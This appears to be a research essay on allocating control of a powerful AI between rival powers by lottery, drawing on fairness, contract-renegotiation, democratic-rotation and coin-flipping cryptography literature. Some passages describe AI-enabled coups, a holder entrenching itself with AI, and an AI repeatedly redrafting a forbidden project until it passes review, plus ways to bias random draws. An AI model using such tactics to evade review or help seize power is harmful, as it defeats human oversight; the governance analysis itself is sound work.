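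Benjamin's demand that his mother toss the coin again fails because it ignores the first toss. *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency* (Trautmann and Wakker, 2010) follows Machina in holding that risks people have already taken still matter. Benjamin can accept getting nothing because he had an equal chance of getting the treat. A mother who cares about equal chances is therefore consistent when she prefers a toss beforehand and honours the result afterwards, and she needs no outside device to hold her to it.

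In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* (2025), the philosophers Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson calculate that if the mother tosses again only when Benjamin loses, he has a ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾ chance of getting the treat, and Abigail has ¼. The second toss would destroy the equal chances that justified the first. Another reason they mention for refusing is that the treat belongs to Abigail once she has won it. If both children had the right to one repeat, their chances would be equal again, but the first toss would decide nothing and the loser of the second could make the same complaint.

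Some economists doubt that the toss has any value of its own. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) argues that a rational and unbiased arbitrator can't strictly prefer a secret coin flip to simply giving the item to one of the claimants, but it allows that the arbitrator could prefer a public flip if the claimants care about procedures. The argument against secret flips has little bearing on rivals for control of an AI, because they would be unlikely to accept a secret draw.

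In practice, many people would give Benjamin his second toss. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) asked people to divide lottery tickets between two equally deserving recipients. One recipient already held all ten red tickets, and most people think it fair to give the other all ten blue ones. The participants then learned that the winning ticket was blue and could divide the blue tickets again. Most commonly, they equalised the chances at the start and then did so again by splitting the blue tickets. This gives the holder of the red tickets a 75% chance overall, the same chance that a second toss gives Benjamin.

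Some participants could also bind themselves in advance. About 40% strictly preferred to do so, and about 30% preferred to stay free to change their minds. But the people most likely to switch were also especially likely to want that freedom. An impartial arbiter could therefore reopen a lottery over an AI without feeling that this was wrong, and might resist any rule against it. Parties that want the result to stand should not give the arbiter the power to order a second draw.

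Benjamin's mother can refuse him a second toss because she is holding the treat. But a loser with its own powerful AI may accept the whole argument against a second toss and still expect a fight to be worth 0.4.

### Contracts that nobody would change

Economists have a general way of dealing with agreements that the parties will later want to change. In *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1990) consider an employer who can't see how hard a manager works. The employer promises higher pay if a project succeeds, which gives the manager a reason to work hard but also exposes the manager to bad luck. The results may take years to arrive, and once the manager has done the work, the risk no longer serves a purpose. A manager who dislikes risk would then accept a lower but certain salary, so the employer offers one and both are better off.

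But the manager can foresee this offer, and has no reason to work hard if pay won't depend on results. Fudenberg and Tirole conclude that the employer can't make hard work certain. The manager must sometimes slack, often enough that an employer who can't tell whether the manager worked hard will leave the risky pay in place.

A contract is renegotiation-proof if, when it can be changed, nobody can propose a replacement that the parties would accept. Fudenberg and Tirole explain why an employer loses nothing by considering only renegotiation-proof contracts. An employer who expects to replace one contract with another can offer the replacement at the start. Nobody will want to change it, because if something better existed, the employer would have proposed that instead. Neeman and Pavlov (2013) credit this principle to the economist Mathias Dewatripont.

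A winner-takes-all lottery between two equally armed parties is not renegotiation-proof, because both know that the loser will demand at least 0.4. The lottery with floors is the renegotiation-proof version.

Neeman and Pavlov note that a contract can generally achieve less if the parties can renegotiate after the outcome is known than if they can renegotiate before it. The coin toss is an example, because a party that walks out beforehand gives up its chance of winning, while a party that has already lost has nothing left to give up.

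Later research found that much depends on who proposes the changes. *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation* (Wickelgren, 2003) summarises this research as showing that the employer's best original contract fails if the employer proposes the new terms but survives if the manager does. In the lottery, the right to make the final offer is worth up to 0.2. *Renegotiation Design With Unverifiable Information* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey, 1994) shows that a buyer and a seller can settle this in their original contract by specifying what happens if talks fail and giving one side all the bargaining power, for example through penalties for delay.

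A lottery agreement could copy this by letting only the winner propose changes and keeping the result of the draw in force if the loser refuses them. If this worked, the loser would get 0.4 and never 0.6. But an armed loser can still go to war, whatever default the agreement sets.

### Forbidding changes

The parties could try to prevent extortion by forbidding all changes after the draw, perhaps with the help of an outsider. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) examines what contracts with a third party achieve when the signatories can renegotiate them. Such a contract is already known to be able to serve as a commitment when nobody can renegotiate it. Suppose A signs one that requires it to pay a bank 0.25 if it ever makes a concession to B. Conceding 0.4 would then leave A with 1 − 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.35, which is less than the 0.4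 it expects from a fight, so its refusal to concede is believable.

B still gains by fighting, so it attacks, whereas without the ban A and B would have settled. The bank would get nothing from a war either, so it would accept a payment of 0.1 to release A from the contract, which would leave A with 0.5 after conceding 0.4 to B. If B expects the bank to release A, the contract doesn't discourage B from making threats.

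A ban works better when combined with a floor. If B already has 0.4, it might still demand more, knowing that A would give up some of its 0.6 to avoid a fight. A firm refusal then protects A, because B gains nothing by attacking. Refusals can cause trouble if the two sides commit to demands that can't both be met, but in the model of repeated bargaining in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025), patient players who can commit easily may almost always commit to moderate demands and waste very little. This is one stable pattern of behaviour that the model permits, and a single transfer of control might not give the parties enough rounds to reach it.

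A total ban would also prevent the sale of computing time, which made the parties better off by a combined 0.05. Both would want an exception for that sale, so they might not keep the ban for long.

The agreement also shouldn't allow every change that both sides want, because a penalty deters less when the parties expect to renegotiate it. Fudenberg and Tirole's employer faces the same problem. Suppose a party that attempts sabotage must close a data centre that both sides use, so that it loses 0.3 and its rival loses 0.05. After a failed attempt, both sides would prefer to leave the data centre open and have the saboteur make a payment of 0.1 to its rival. A party considering sabotage can predict this deal, so it expects to lose only 0.1 if it fails. The agreement should therefore allow voluntary trades but forbid the parties from waiving penalties for breaking it.

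### Telling a sale from a ransom

Anyone applying such a rule has to decide whether a change is voluntary. A sensible test is whether both sides do better than they would if everyone honoured the draw. Selling computing time to B passes because it raises A's holdings from 1 to 1.02. If A gives B 0.4 to prevent an attack, A's holdings fall to 0.6, so the payment fails. If the test instead compared the change with a fight, from which A expects only 0.4, the payment would count as a gain of 0.2, and every successful threat would wrongly pass as a voluntary trade.

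The loser may try to disguise extortion as a trade by offering something in return. A promise not to attack can't count, because the loser already made that promise when it entered the lottery. Other offers are harder to judge. The loser might offer scientific advice in exchange for a large share of the AI's computing time, and a frightened winner might claim that the advice is extremely valuable.

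The parties could make this harder by recording, before the draw, what the main assets are worth to each of them and banning any later sale below the winner's recorded value. Each party would have some reason to exaggerate its values to protect itself if it won. Exaggerated values would block some honest sales but would not allow a ransom disguised as a sale.

Gifts are the most difficult case because a generous winner's gift to the loser looks exactly like giving in to a threat that the loser made privately or didn't need to state. The parties can avoid most of this difficulty by deciding how generous to be before the draw, when neither knows who will benefit, and adding that amount to the floor. An outside reviewer could then treat any large gift after the draw as a sign of a threat.

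## Does drawing again at intervals make losing acceptable?

A loser has less reason to fight if it will have another chance to win. The parties could draw lots to control the AI for a limited term, then draw again each time a term ends.

In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), the political scientist Adam Przeworski imagined a country that tosses a coin, not necessarily a fair one, to decide whether the government stays for another term or leaves. He argued that rival parties might obey the result even if nobody enforced it. The losers would gain in the short run by rebelling, but could gain more in the long run by waiting for a toss they might win. The winners would gain in the short run by ending the tosses, but that would provoke a violent revolt.

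He set out two conditions. Suppose the winner of a toss takes a share *x* of the benefits of office, which is more than half, and the loser gets 1 − *x*. Let *e* be the chance that the current winner also wins the next toss. Keeping to the arrangement is then worth

*DW* = *x* + *VW*(*e*, *x*) to the winner, and

*DL* = (1 − *x*) + *VL*(1 − *e*, *x*) to the loser,

where *VW* and *VL* are the values today of what each expects from all later rounds. If *RW* and *RL* are what each expects from a violent conflict, the tosses can continue peacefully when *DW* > *RW* and *DL* > *RL*. In words, both the side that has just won and the side that has just lost must expect more from this term and all future tosses than from fighting.

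### What the loser is waiting for

Suppose the AI produces benefits worth 1 in every term, of which the holder takes 0.8 and the other party gets 0.2. Each toss gives both parties an equal chance of control. A fight gives the victor permanent control but destroys 0.2 of the benefits in every term, including the current one, so a fight between equals has an expected value of 0.4 a term to each. Both parties care somewhat less about the future than the present, giving the next term a weight of *δ* relative to this one, the term after that *δ*², and so on.

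These weights add up to 1/(1 − *δ*), so fighting is worth 0.4/(1 − *δ*) to the loser. Complying is worth 0.2 now and an average of 0.5 in each later term, for a total of 0.2 + 0.5*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* shows that the loser complies if 0.2 + 0.3*δ* is at least 0.4, so *δ* must be at least two thirds.

If the winner takes everything, the loser gets nothing this term and complies only if 0.5*δ* is at least 0.4, so *δ* must be at least 0.8. If the parties draw only once, the loser gets 0.2 in every term when it could expect 0.4 from fighting, so it would not comply however patient it was.

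The length of a term matters because the loser has to wait that long for the next draw. A party that discounts the future by 5% a year values a benefit just under eight years away at two thirds of the same benefit today, and one a little over four years away at 0.8. Those are the longest terms it would wait through in the two cases.

The holder may also take less than the rules allow. Przeworski showed that incumbents who can set their own share may still limit it if a rebellion would hurt both sides enough. A loser with a *δ* of 0.5 would fight a holder that took a share of 0.8 but would accept one that took 0.7, so the holder does better by giving up the extra 0.1 than by provoking a fight.

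All this assumes that the loser expects the next toss to take place. Good Authority, a political science website, describes how a loser can stop expecting it. If one party tries to overturn a result, its rival infers that it may never win again while that party governs, and becomes less willing to follow the rules itself. Suppose a loser with a *δ* of 0.9 thinks that either all the later tosses will take place or none will, and that if none do, it will be left with 0.2 forever. It complies only if it thinks the tosses have at least a 74% chance of continuing.

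### What the holder does when its term ends

When the next toss is due, tossing gives the holder an average of 0.5 a term. If it refuses and the other party fights, it gets an average of 0.8 times its chance of winning. So it refuses once that chance exceeds 62.5%, the same point at which a strong party would have rejected a fair toss at the outset. Patience makes no difference, because the benefits of both options begin in the same term.

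A holder could also toss the coin, stay if it wins and fight only if it loses. It would then be a loser with a holder's strength. If *w* is its chance of winning the fight, it hands over control only if 0.2 + 0.3*δ* is at least 0.8*w*. With a *δ* of 0.9, it hands over only if *w* is at most 58.75%. With a *δ* of two thirds, which was just enough to satisfy a loser of equal strength, *w* can be at most 50%, so a holder that gained any strength during its term would fight.

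The threat of revolt may be weaker than Przeworski supposed. Bidner, Francois and Trebbi (2015) point out in *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* that a leader who breaks the rules can offer to "forgive and forget". Suppose the holder skips a toss, keeps its 0.8 for another term and promises to toss next time. If the other party accepts, it gets 0.2 now and an even chance later, the same as if it had lost the toss. Any party patient enough to accept a defeat is therefore patient enough to accept a skipped toss, and the holder can repeat the offer the next term.

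Their model contains only members of a ruling elite, who can threaten one another with coups, and voters, who can't remove anyone. The voters still matter because they never re-elect a leader who has ignored a defeat. Such a leader would lose every future election, so the leader can't credibly offer to return to the old arrangement. Rivals would therefore prefer a coup, and a leader who loses an election steps down to avoid one. By contrast, a coin toss would give a leader who had skipped an earlier toss the same odds as before. Bidner and his co-authors think this helps explain why rival elites so often share power through elections and so rarely by taking turns or tossing coins.

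They also find that leaders step down only if staying would leave them exposed to coups. A leader with plenty of money to hand out can buy off rivals and stay, which is how they explain why oil wealth favours autocracy. The same could happen in the running example. A holder that stopped tossing and gave the other party 0.4 a term would keep 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 it expects from tossing. If the other party believed the transfers would continue, it would have no reason to revolt. Computing time and the goods an AI produces are probably about as easy to hand out as oil money.

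### What elections have that a coin lacks

Other explanations of why election losers comply depend on ordinary citizens. In *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006), Fearon considers a population in which each person sees only part of what the ruler does and nobody wants to rebel alone. A regular election date lets them coordinate, because everyone can see whether the ruler has cancelled the vote and knows that everyone else can see it too. In *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power* (2013), Little, Tucker and LaGatta likewise treat the electoral rule as a focal point, which people use to decide when to protest against a leader who won't leave office.

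A public draw date could do the same for smaller states or companies that would have to act together against the holder. It would do less for a single loser, which has nobody to coordinate with.

Przeworski thought that voting also helps because the count roughly shows how many people would fight for each side. The losers learn that they would probably lose a war, and the winners learn not to take too much. He conceded that this stops working once war becomes professional and technical. A coin toss never provides this information, and a loser with its own AI would have to judge its chances by other means.

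The record of elections is mixed. Przeworski, in his lecture *Democracy* (2024), counts 555 changes of power through elections since the Second World War and 320 through coups. *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (2014), an article from the London School of Economics, reports that 68 countries had never had a peaceful electoral handover between parties as of 2008. But Przeworski finds that democracies don't break down by force once office has changed hands a few times, because by then everyone has learned that losing is bearable and that they can win later. If draws for an AI followed this pattern, the first few would be the most dangerous, and a holder might need only one term to prevent further draws.

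Wealth seems to make losing easier to accept. When Przeworski wrote in 1999, no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1976. In *Democracy as an equilibrium* (2005), he explains that parties in rich societies have too much to lose by turning against democracy. This effect could be strong for Forethought's two powers, which care about the order of magnitude of their resources. If the loser of a draw kept 2,000 of the 10,000 units, it would value them at 3.3, the base-10 logarithm of 2,000. A fight with an even chance of ending up with 8,000 units or 1 would be worth only 1.95, so the loser would accept even a permanent defeat.

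### Could one term be enough to entrench the winner?

A modest advantage would take the holder's chance of winning a fight past 62.5%. If each party's chance equals its share of their combined strength, the holder needs to be only two thirds stronger than the other party. If the two started equal, and the holder's strength doubled every year while the other party's doubled every two years, the holder would reach that point in about a year and a half. About six months before that, a holder with a *δ* of 0.9 would already refuse to hand over control if it lost a draw.

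The holder's lead may widen even if it grows no faster than its rival does at the same stage of development. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that if growth keeps accelerating, a small lead becomes proportionally larger even when everyone is on the same path. Suppose a party's output is 1 divided by the number of years left until some date. A party with ten years left is 10% ahead of one with eleven. Eight and a half years later, they have 1.5 and 2.5 years left, and the leader is 67% ahead. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* describes this as a way for the leading country in AI to gain a decisive advantage without breaking any international norms. If the holder gained its advantage this way, a loser could not accuse it of breaking a promise.

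It is uncertain whether a loser could keep up with the holder between draws. A model by the research organisation RAND compares rival blocs by how advanced their AI is, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware and capital they have accumulated. In the model, the rivals converge under some conditions, but under others the gap becomes essentially permanent. A loser with its own advanced AI, chips and capital is better placed to keep up than one that depends on the holder.

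AI could also remove a restraint on leaders who want to stay in power. Even dictators need soldiers and officials to obey them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that a leader could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to the leader, or use exclusive access to advanced AI to develop weapons and hack into military systems. Unlike an outgoing president, who usually needs many people's help to ignore a defeat, an outgoing holder of a powerful AI might need hardly anyone's. Several years of unrestricted control would probably take an equal party past 62.5%, but a term of a few months might not.

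If terms were very short, no holder could finish a long project. Przeworski's figures may reflect the same trade-off in democracies, which were most stable when the head of government changed more often than once every five years but less often than once every two years.

### Limits on the holder

The most obvious limit is on how much the holder takes. *Elections as a conflict processing mechanism* (Przeworski, Rivero and Xi, 2015) finds that parties hold competitive elections when the outcome makes some difference but not too much. It also finds that in divided societies, limiting what winners can do makes such elections possible under a wider range of military balances. The running example gives a similar result, although the effect on the holder is small.

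| Holder's share of each term | Weight that an equal loser must give the next term | Highest chance of winning a fight at which a defeated holder hands over, if *δ* is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 56.25% |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 58.75% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 61.25% |

Giving the holder a smaller share does a lot to satisfy the loser. If the holder takes 0.6, the loser needs no patience, because it already gets the 0.4 it could win by fighting. But even an equal split would raise the figure in the last column only to 62.5%. A holder that has become much stronger will refuse to leave however small its share in office, so the parties also have to limit how much stronger it can become.

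One way is to keep both sides growing in proportion. Forethought suggests this for agreements between great powers, with each side retaliating against small violations before they add up. It would work only if each side could see the other's capabilities, no single violation could be decisive, and both sides cared enough about future cooperation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty applied a similar idea to nuclear weapons by limiting missile defences so that both superpowers remained vulnerable. Under a rule of proportional growth, the holder would have to share any new weapon or chip design with the other party or leave it unused.

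The parties could also restrict the AI itself. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that AI systems follow the law, that several independent groups have access to the most capable ones, that militaries buy from more than one supplier, and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. Technically enforced terms of service and outside oversight are harder to remove, because a leader can't do it alone.

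*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) describes another weakness of written limits, using a model of governments that make administrative decisions with AI. Officials can trust such a system only if it checks each decision against stable, recorded criteria, but a later government with worse intentions inherits those criteria and can learn exactly what passes. Once the rules already deter blatant violations, making them more standardised can therefore increase the danger. The holder of a powerful AI could have it keep redrafting a forbidden project until a version passed review, so Peterson's model includes safeguards against repeated probing as well as rules about what is allowed.

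The holder can also build its advantage gradually. Fearon calls subtle fraud the potential Achilles' heel of elections, because elected rulers often dismantle democracy in steps too small to set off a rebellion. If a holder's chance of winning a fight started at 50% and rose by two percentage points a month, it would pass 62.5% in the seventh month, but no single month's increase would seem worth a war. Independent monitors can make such steps easier to see. Fearon cites a study of Armenia's 2003 presidential election, in which the incumbent's first-round vote was almost 6% lower on average at polling stations with observers.

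Elections also punish a ruler who governs badly, which a coin toss can't do. In one of Fearon's models, citizens see only how well off they are, which depends partly on luck. Without elections, they have to rebel whenever times are bad, because otherwise the ruler could steal and blame bad luck. With elections, they can vote the ruler out instead, and they only need to threaten rebellion. A holder that faces an even coin toss however it behaves doesn't have this incentive to govern well. If the other party can't tell theft from bad luck, it will have to tolerate some theft or start some unnecessary fights.

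### Why toss a coin when a contract could fix the shares?

Przeworski asked why the parties don't simply divide the benefits according to their strength if everyone knows how a fight would turn out. He answered that no contract can cover every situation. Somebody has to decide the matters it leaves out, and whoever has this discretion can use it to weaken the others, gain still more power and eventually ignore the contract. He therefore proposed that the parties write down whatever they can agree on and let the remaining discretion change hands at random.

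This fits a powerful AI well. Two parties could agree to split its computing time equally, but they couldn't list everything it might discover. If it found a way for either party to disable the other's data centres, whoever could decide what to do with that discovery would gain far more than the value of half the computing time.

Fearon, who had worked on the coin-toss model with Przeworski, made two objections to it. He argued that if the parties dislike risk and can divide the benefits, both would prefer to let one of them manage the government, with an understanding that any breach would lead to a fight. He also thought elections would be a bizarrely elaborate way to produce a random result, since the parties could toss a coin weighted to match their military strength. The second objection supports using a lottery. The first matters more for an AI, and it depends on whether the other side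 could detect a breach in time to fight.

Fearon's version of the model, in which the winner of each toss takes everything, shows how closely the odds of a toss must match the odds of a fight. If a party would win a fight with probability *q*, and the fight would destroy a fraction *d* of the benefits, its chance in each toss must lie between *q*(1 − *d*) and *q*(1 − *d*) + *d*. For equal parties and a fight that destroys 0.2, the range is 40% to 60%. In the running example, where the loser of each toss still gets 0.2, it widens to between one third and two thirds. These ranges compare drawing with fighting before a toss, so a party that has just lost must also be patient enough to wait for the next one. If one term in office raised the holder's chance in a fight to 70%, fighting would be worth 0.56 a term to it. It would then need at least a 60% chance in each toss and would no longer accept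 an even one. The parties could give it better odds, but it would then win more often and have more time in office to grow stronger.

Przeworski's solution therefore works only if power changes hands faster than it accumulates. A temporary ruler with as much discretion as a permanent one is also dangerous, and equally so if the term is long enough.

### Agreements with an end date

A time limit can make an agreement easier to sign. Forethought gives the example of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Forethought suggests that powers could agree on the resources they expect to use in the next 20 years and negotiate the rest later.

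But it warns that whoever is stronger when the agreement expires will get better terms. If both sides know the date, they may race to be the stronger one by then, and the agreement may collapse before it expires.

A series of tosses with a known end has the same weakness. Suppose everyone expects a fight after the final term. The loser of the last toss would get 0.2 for one term and then fight anyway, so it does better to fight immediately for 0.4 a term. The parties can foresee this, so the loser of the second-to-last toss also gains nothing by waiting, and the same is true for every earlier toss. The parties can avoid this by never setting a last toss, unless they expect an AI to give some holder a decisive strategic advantage by a particular date, because the toss before that date would then be the last one that mattered.

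If the odds were fixed permanently, the parties would formally have nothing to negotiate. They would still have reason to race, because a party that reached a 70% chance of winning a fight could refuse any draw that gave it less than a 60% chance of winning.

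## How can every party be sure the draw was fair?

The examples so far have used a fair coin that both parties knew was fair. Rivals can't take that for granted when each has AI that might predict or alter a computer's random numbers. A loser that suspects cheating may fight when it would have accepted a fair defeat, and a loser that wants to fight anyway can pretend to suspect cheating.

### What the parties have to settle first

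Nobody should be able to predict or influence the number that decides the draw. Eddie Tipton, head of information security at an association that runs games for American state lotteries, secretly added code that made its number generator predictable on a few dates each year but left it working normally on all others. Tipton and his associates won or tried to claim prizes in five states before he pleaded guilty in 2017.

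Everyone should also be able to check the result. Nobody should be able to stop the draw once they see who is about to win, or demand a second toss afterwards, as Benjamin did.

Finally, the parties need to publish a rule for turning the number into a winner before the number exists. Suppose they agree to use tomorrow's stock prices but leave the details until later. If there are ten reasonable ways to read a winner from the prices, and each independently gives a party a 50% chance of winning, a party that could choose among them afterwards would have a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of finding one that makes it the winner. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, avoids this problem when it picks volunteers for its nominating committee. It publishes in advance a numbered list of candidates, the formula and the future events that will supply the numbers,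 such as state lottery results, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

### Sealed numbers

Two parties can also generate a random number together by a method called commit-and-reveal. Suppose each party secretly chooses a number, and they agree beforehand that A wins if the sum is even and B wins if it is odd. A chooses 37 and B chooses 58. Each publishes a fingerprint of its number, made with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. Once both fingerprints are public, the parties reveal their numbers, and each checks that the other's number produces the fingerprint it published. The sum is 95, so B wins.

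Neither party has to trust the other to choose at random. If B's number is equally likely to be odd or even, the sum is too, whatever number A chose.

If each party sealed only a number from 1 to 100, B could compute all 100 fingerprints and see which one matches A's, so each party also seals a long random string. A could also cheat by waiting for B's fingerprint, publishing the same one as its own, and repeating whatever B later reveals. Two equal numbers always have an even sum, so A would always win. Requiring each party to include its own name in the sealed text prevents this.

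The method also works for unequal odds. To give A a 70% chance of winning and B a 30% chance, the parties can add their numbers, divide by 100, and keep the remainder. A wins if the remainder is from 0 to 69, and B wins if it is from 70 to 99.

Blum (1981) devised an early scheme of this kind in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*. In his example, Alice and Bob are divorced, live in different cities, and want to toss a coin for the car. Bob doesn't want Alice to toss the coin and just tell him he has lost.

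Bob multiplies two secret prime numbers and sends Alice the product. Blum used 80-digit primes, but 7 and 11, whose product is 77, show how it works. Alice secretly picks a number, say 10, squares it, and sends Bob the remainder after dividing by 77, which is 23. Four numbers give 23 this way: 10, 67, 32 and 45. A quick calculation called the Jacobi symbol gives +1 for the first two and −1 for the others. Bob can't tell which number Alice started from, so he guesses +1 or −1. Alice then reveals the 10, and Bob checks it and sees whether he guessed correctly.

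If Bob guessed +1, Alice would like to claim that she had picked 32, but she doesn't know that 32 would work. If she did, she could subtract 10 to get 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77, and she would have found Bob's secret primes. So she can cheat only if she can factor his product. Blum assumed that 1,000 of the best supercomputers of the time could not factor a product of the size he proposed within five years, and set a five-year limit on disputes. Researchers factored a number of that size in 2003.

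### The party that opens last

In both schemes, a party that learns the result first can quit if it has lost. If B reveals its 58 first, A can add its own 37, see that it has lost, and go silent, perhaps blaming a broken connection. If the parties then start again, A's overall chance of winning rises from 50% to 75%. If A can do this three times, it rises to almost 94%.

Blum saw that Alice might dislike the result and claim that Bob never sent his guess, so he had the parties sign their messages and gave a court the power to force an unwilling party to finish. Rivals for control of a powerful AI have no court that could force them to finish.

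Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that no exchange of messages can fully solve the problem for two parties. If they exchange messages over *r* rounds and always agree on the result when both are honest, a cheat can shift the probability of the other party getting a particular result away from 50% by at least 0.5/(4*r* + 1). This is 10 percentage points for one round and about 0.12 percentage points for 100 rounds.

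The proof tracks each party's fallback result, which is what it would announce if the other stopped responding. The two fallback results are unrelated before any messages are sent and match by the end, so at some point in between, one party must know more about the final result than the other's fallback reflects. A cheating party doesn't need much computing power to exploit this. It behaves honestly, works out its own fallback result at each round, and quits at the right moment.

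Cleve also described a scheme that gets fairly close to the limit. The parties generate many random bits, one per round, and the majority decides the winner. If a party quits, random bits replace its contribution, so quitting changes the count by at most one, which rarely changes the winner. The possible bias is of the order of 1/√*r*, or around 1% for 10,000 rounds. Cryptographers later found a two-party protocol that reduces it to the order of 1/*r*. The same limit holds for larger groups once at least half the members may cheat, but Beimel, Omri and Orlov note in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* that for more than two decades the best known protocols had more bias than the limit requires.

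A bias of 0.1% would hardly matter to parties that stand to save 0.2 of the prize. But in a majority vote over thousands of rounds, an armed party that falls well behind knows before the draw ends that it will probably lose, and it can use the remaining time to prepare an attack.

### Making refusal useless

The simplest remedy is a rule that whoever refuses to open its number loses. If A sees that it has lost, it gains nothing by staying silent. This doesn't contradict Cleve's limit, which covers bias in either direction, because a party can still make itself lose by quitting. No party in a winner-takes-all draw wants to do that.

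Under this rule, B might win by disabling A's communications during the hour set aside for opening. To prevent this, the parties would need several separate channels, neutral witnesses and a deadline long enough for A to deliver its number by hand if necessary.

It also fails against collusion among three or more parties. Suppose A, B and C each have a one-third chance, and A and C have secretly agreed to share the prize. If C opens last and sees that B is about to win, it refuses to open. C is then excluded, and A and B draw again. This raises A and C's combined chance of winning from ⅔ to ⅔ + ⅓ × ½ = ⅚, and C gives up only a ticket that had already lost. Making C forfeit a deposit as well would help only if the deposit were worth more than C expects to gain by refusing. Refusing gives A a half chance of winning, so if C expects half the prize when A wins, the deposit must exceed a quarter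 of the prize.

A delay function deals with refusal by hiding the result from everyone until it is too late to withdraw. The parties publish their numbers by noon, and the combined number then goes through a long calculation. Each step requires the answer to the previous one, so extra computers don't speed it up. If the calculation takes at least an hour, a party that submits at 11:59 can't know whether its number wins. Well-designed delay functions also produce a short proof that lets anyone check the answer quickly.

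It is hard to know how fast a rival can calculate. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle of this type that he expected to take about 35 years, even for someone who bought a faster computer every year. A programmer solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years on an ordinary machine, and another team used specialised chips to solve it in about two months, 210 times faster than Rivest expected. If rivals misjudged a ten-hour delay by the same factor, one of them could get the answer in under three minutes. It could also test thousands of candidate numbers at once on separate machines and submit one that won.

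Another remedy is to let other people open the numbers. B can hide its 58 in the equation of a line, *y* = 58 + 7*x*, and give three trustees one value each, 65, 72 and 79, for *x* = 1, 2 and 3. Any two trustees can draw the line through their points and find 58 where it crosses the *y*-axis. One trustee can't do this, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use more trustees and require more of them to combine their shares. They also calculate with remainders, so that a single share reveals nothing. Once B has handed out the shares, it can't stop the draw by refusing to open its number.

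This avoids Cleve's limit because most of the trustees are honest, which two rivals on their own can't assume. If each rival appoints half the trustees, either side can block the draw when the threshold is more than half, and either side can read the numbers early when it is half or less. They need some outside trustees who would refuse to help either of them cheat.

### Public beacons

The parties could also use random numbers that somebody else already publishes. The US standards agency NIST runs a beacon that issues 512 random bits every minute, signed and linked to the previous ones so that NIST can't change old results unnoticed. Each release also includes a cryptographic commitment to part of the next one. But NIST's own equipment produces the numbers, so users have to trust NIST not to look at them early or select convenient ones. China would be unlikely to accept numbers from an American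 government agency in a draw against the United States.

The drand network spreads that trust across universities, companies and other organisations, each of which holds a share of a secret signing key. At fixed intervals, every three seconds in one of its services, the members sign the number of the current round. Partial signatures from a quorum of members combine into a single signature, which becomes the random number. Each round has only one valid signature, so the members can't choose between results. Because a quorum is enough, the network can still produce a number if a few members are missing. Users still have to trust that a quorum won't collude, since it could reconstruct the key and calculate future results.

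The Ethereum blockchain produces random numbers by mixing in a contribution from each computer that adds a block. A computer can't choose its contribution, but it can withhold its block. One that controls the final block before the draw can therefore choose between two results, which lets it win a 50-50 draw 75% of the time. With the final two blocks, it can choose among four results and win almost 94% of the time. It loses the reward for any block it withholds, but that reward is trivial compared with control of a powerful AI.

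Studies of Ethereum have mostly looked at a smaller prize, the right to add more blocks. Kaya Alpturer and Matthew Weinberg calculated in 2024 that a participant with 20% of the stake could use such manipulation to add 20.68% of blocks. Ábel Nagy and colleagues searched Ethereum's history for it and in 2025 reported no statistically significant evidence of it. We can't infer much from either result about a single draw with an enormous prize, because someone might gladly sacrifice blocks or buy influence over them to win it.

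A 2025 quantum beacon from NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder can show that nobody, including the maker of the equipment, determined its results in advance. It measures pairs of entangled photons at separate stations, and the measurements match more closely than any predetermined results could. The beacon produced certified numbers in 7,434 of its first 7,454 attempts. The parties would still have to trust the operators to run the experiment as described and not discard results, though linked records held by separate organisations make tampering easier to detect.

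In the other system, a team that included JPMorgan Chase and the quantum computing company Quantinuum sent difficult problems to a 56-qubit quantum computer and used supercomputers to check a sample of its answers. The answers came back faster than the team thought any ordinary computer could produce them, so they had to contain fresh randomness. That argument depends on the problems being hard for ordinary computers, so a party whose AI had found a shortcut for solving them could fake the answers.

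### What AI broke in 2026, and what it didn't

Most of these methods depend on certain mathematical problems being hard, which nobody has proved. A party with a powerful AI may privately know that one of these problems is easy.

This became a practical concern in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported no immediate threat to the public and withheld their methods. The NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026), neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected standards.

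In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the algorithms the NSA singles out that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of the internet, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had believed. The NSA's list also includes pairing-based cryptography, and Valsorda points out that BLS12-381, a widely used curve for it, is about the same size.

Both drand and Ethereum use BLS12-381. If the inference is right and the attack becomes practical, someone could work out drand's secret key from its public one and calculate every future result without any member's help. A party with this ability couldn't change the results, which would still pass every check, but it could propose a draw date on which it already knew it would win.

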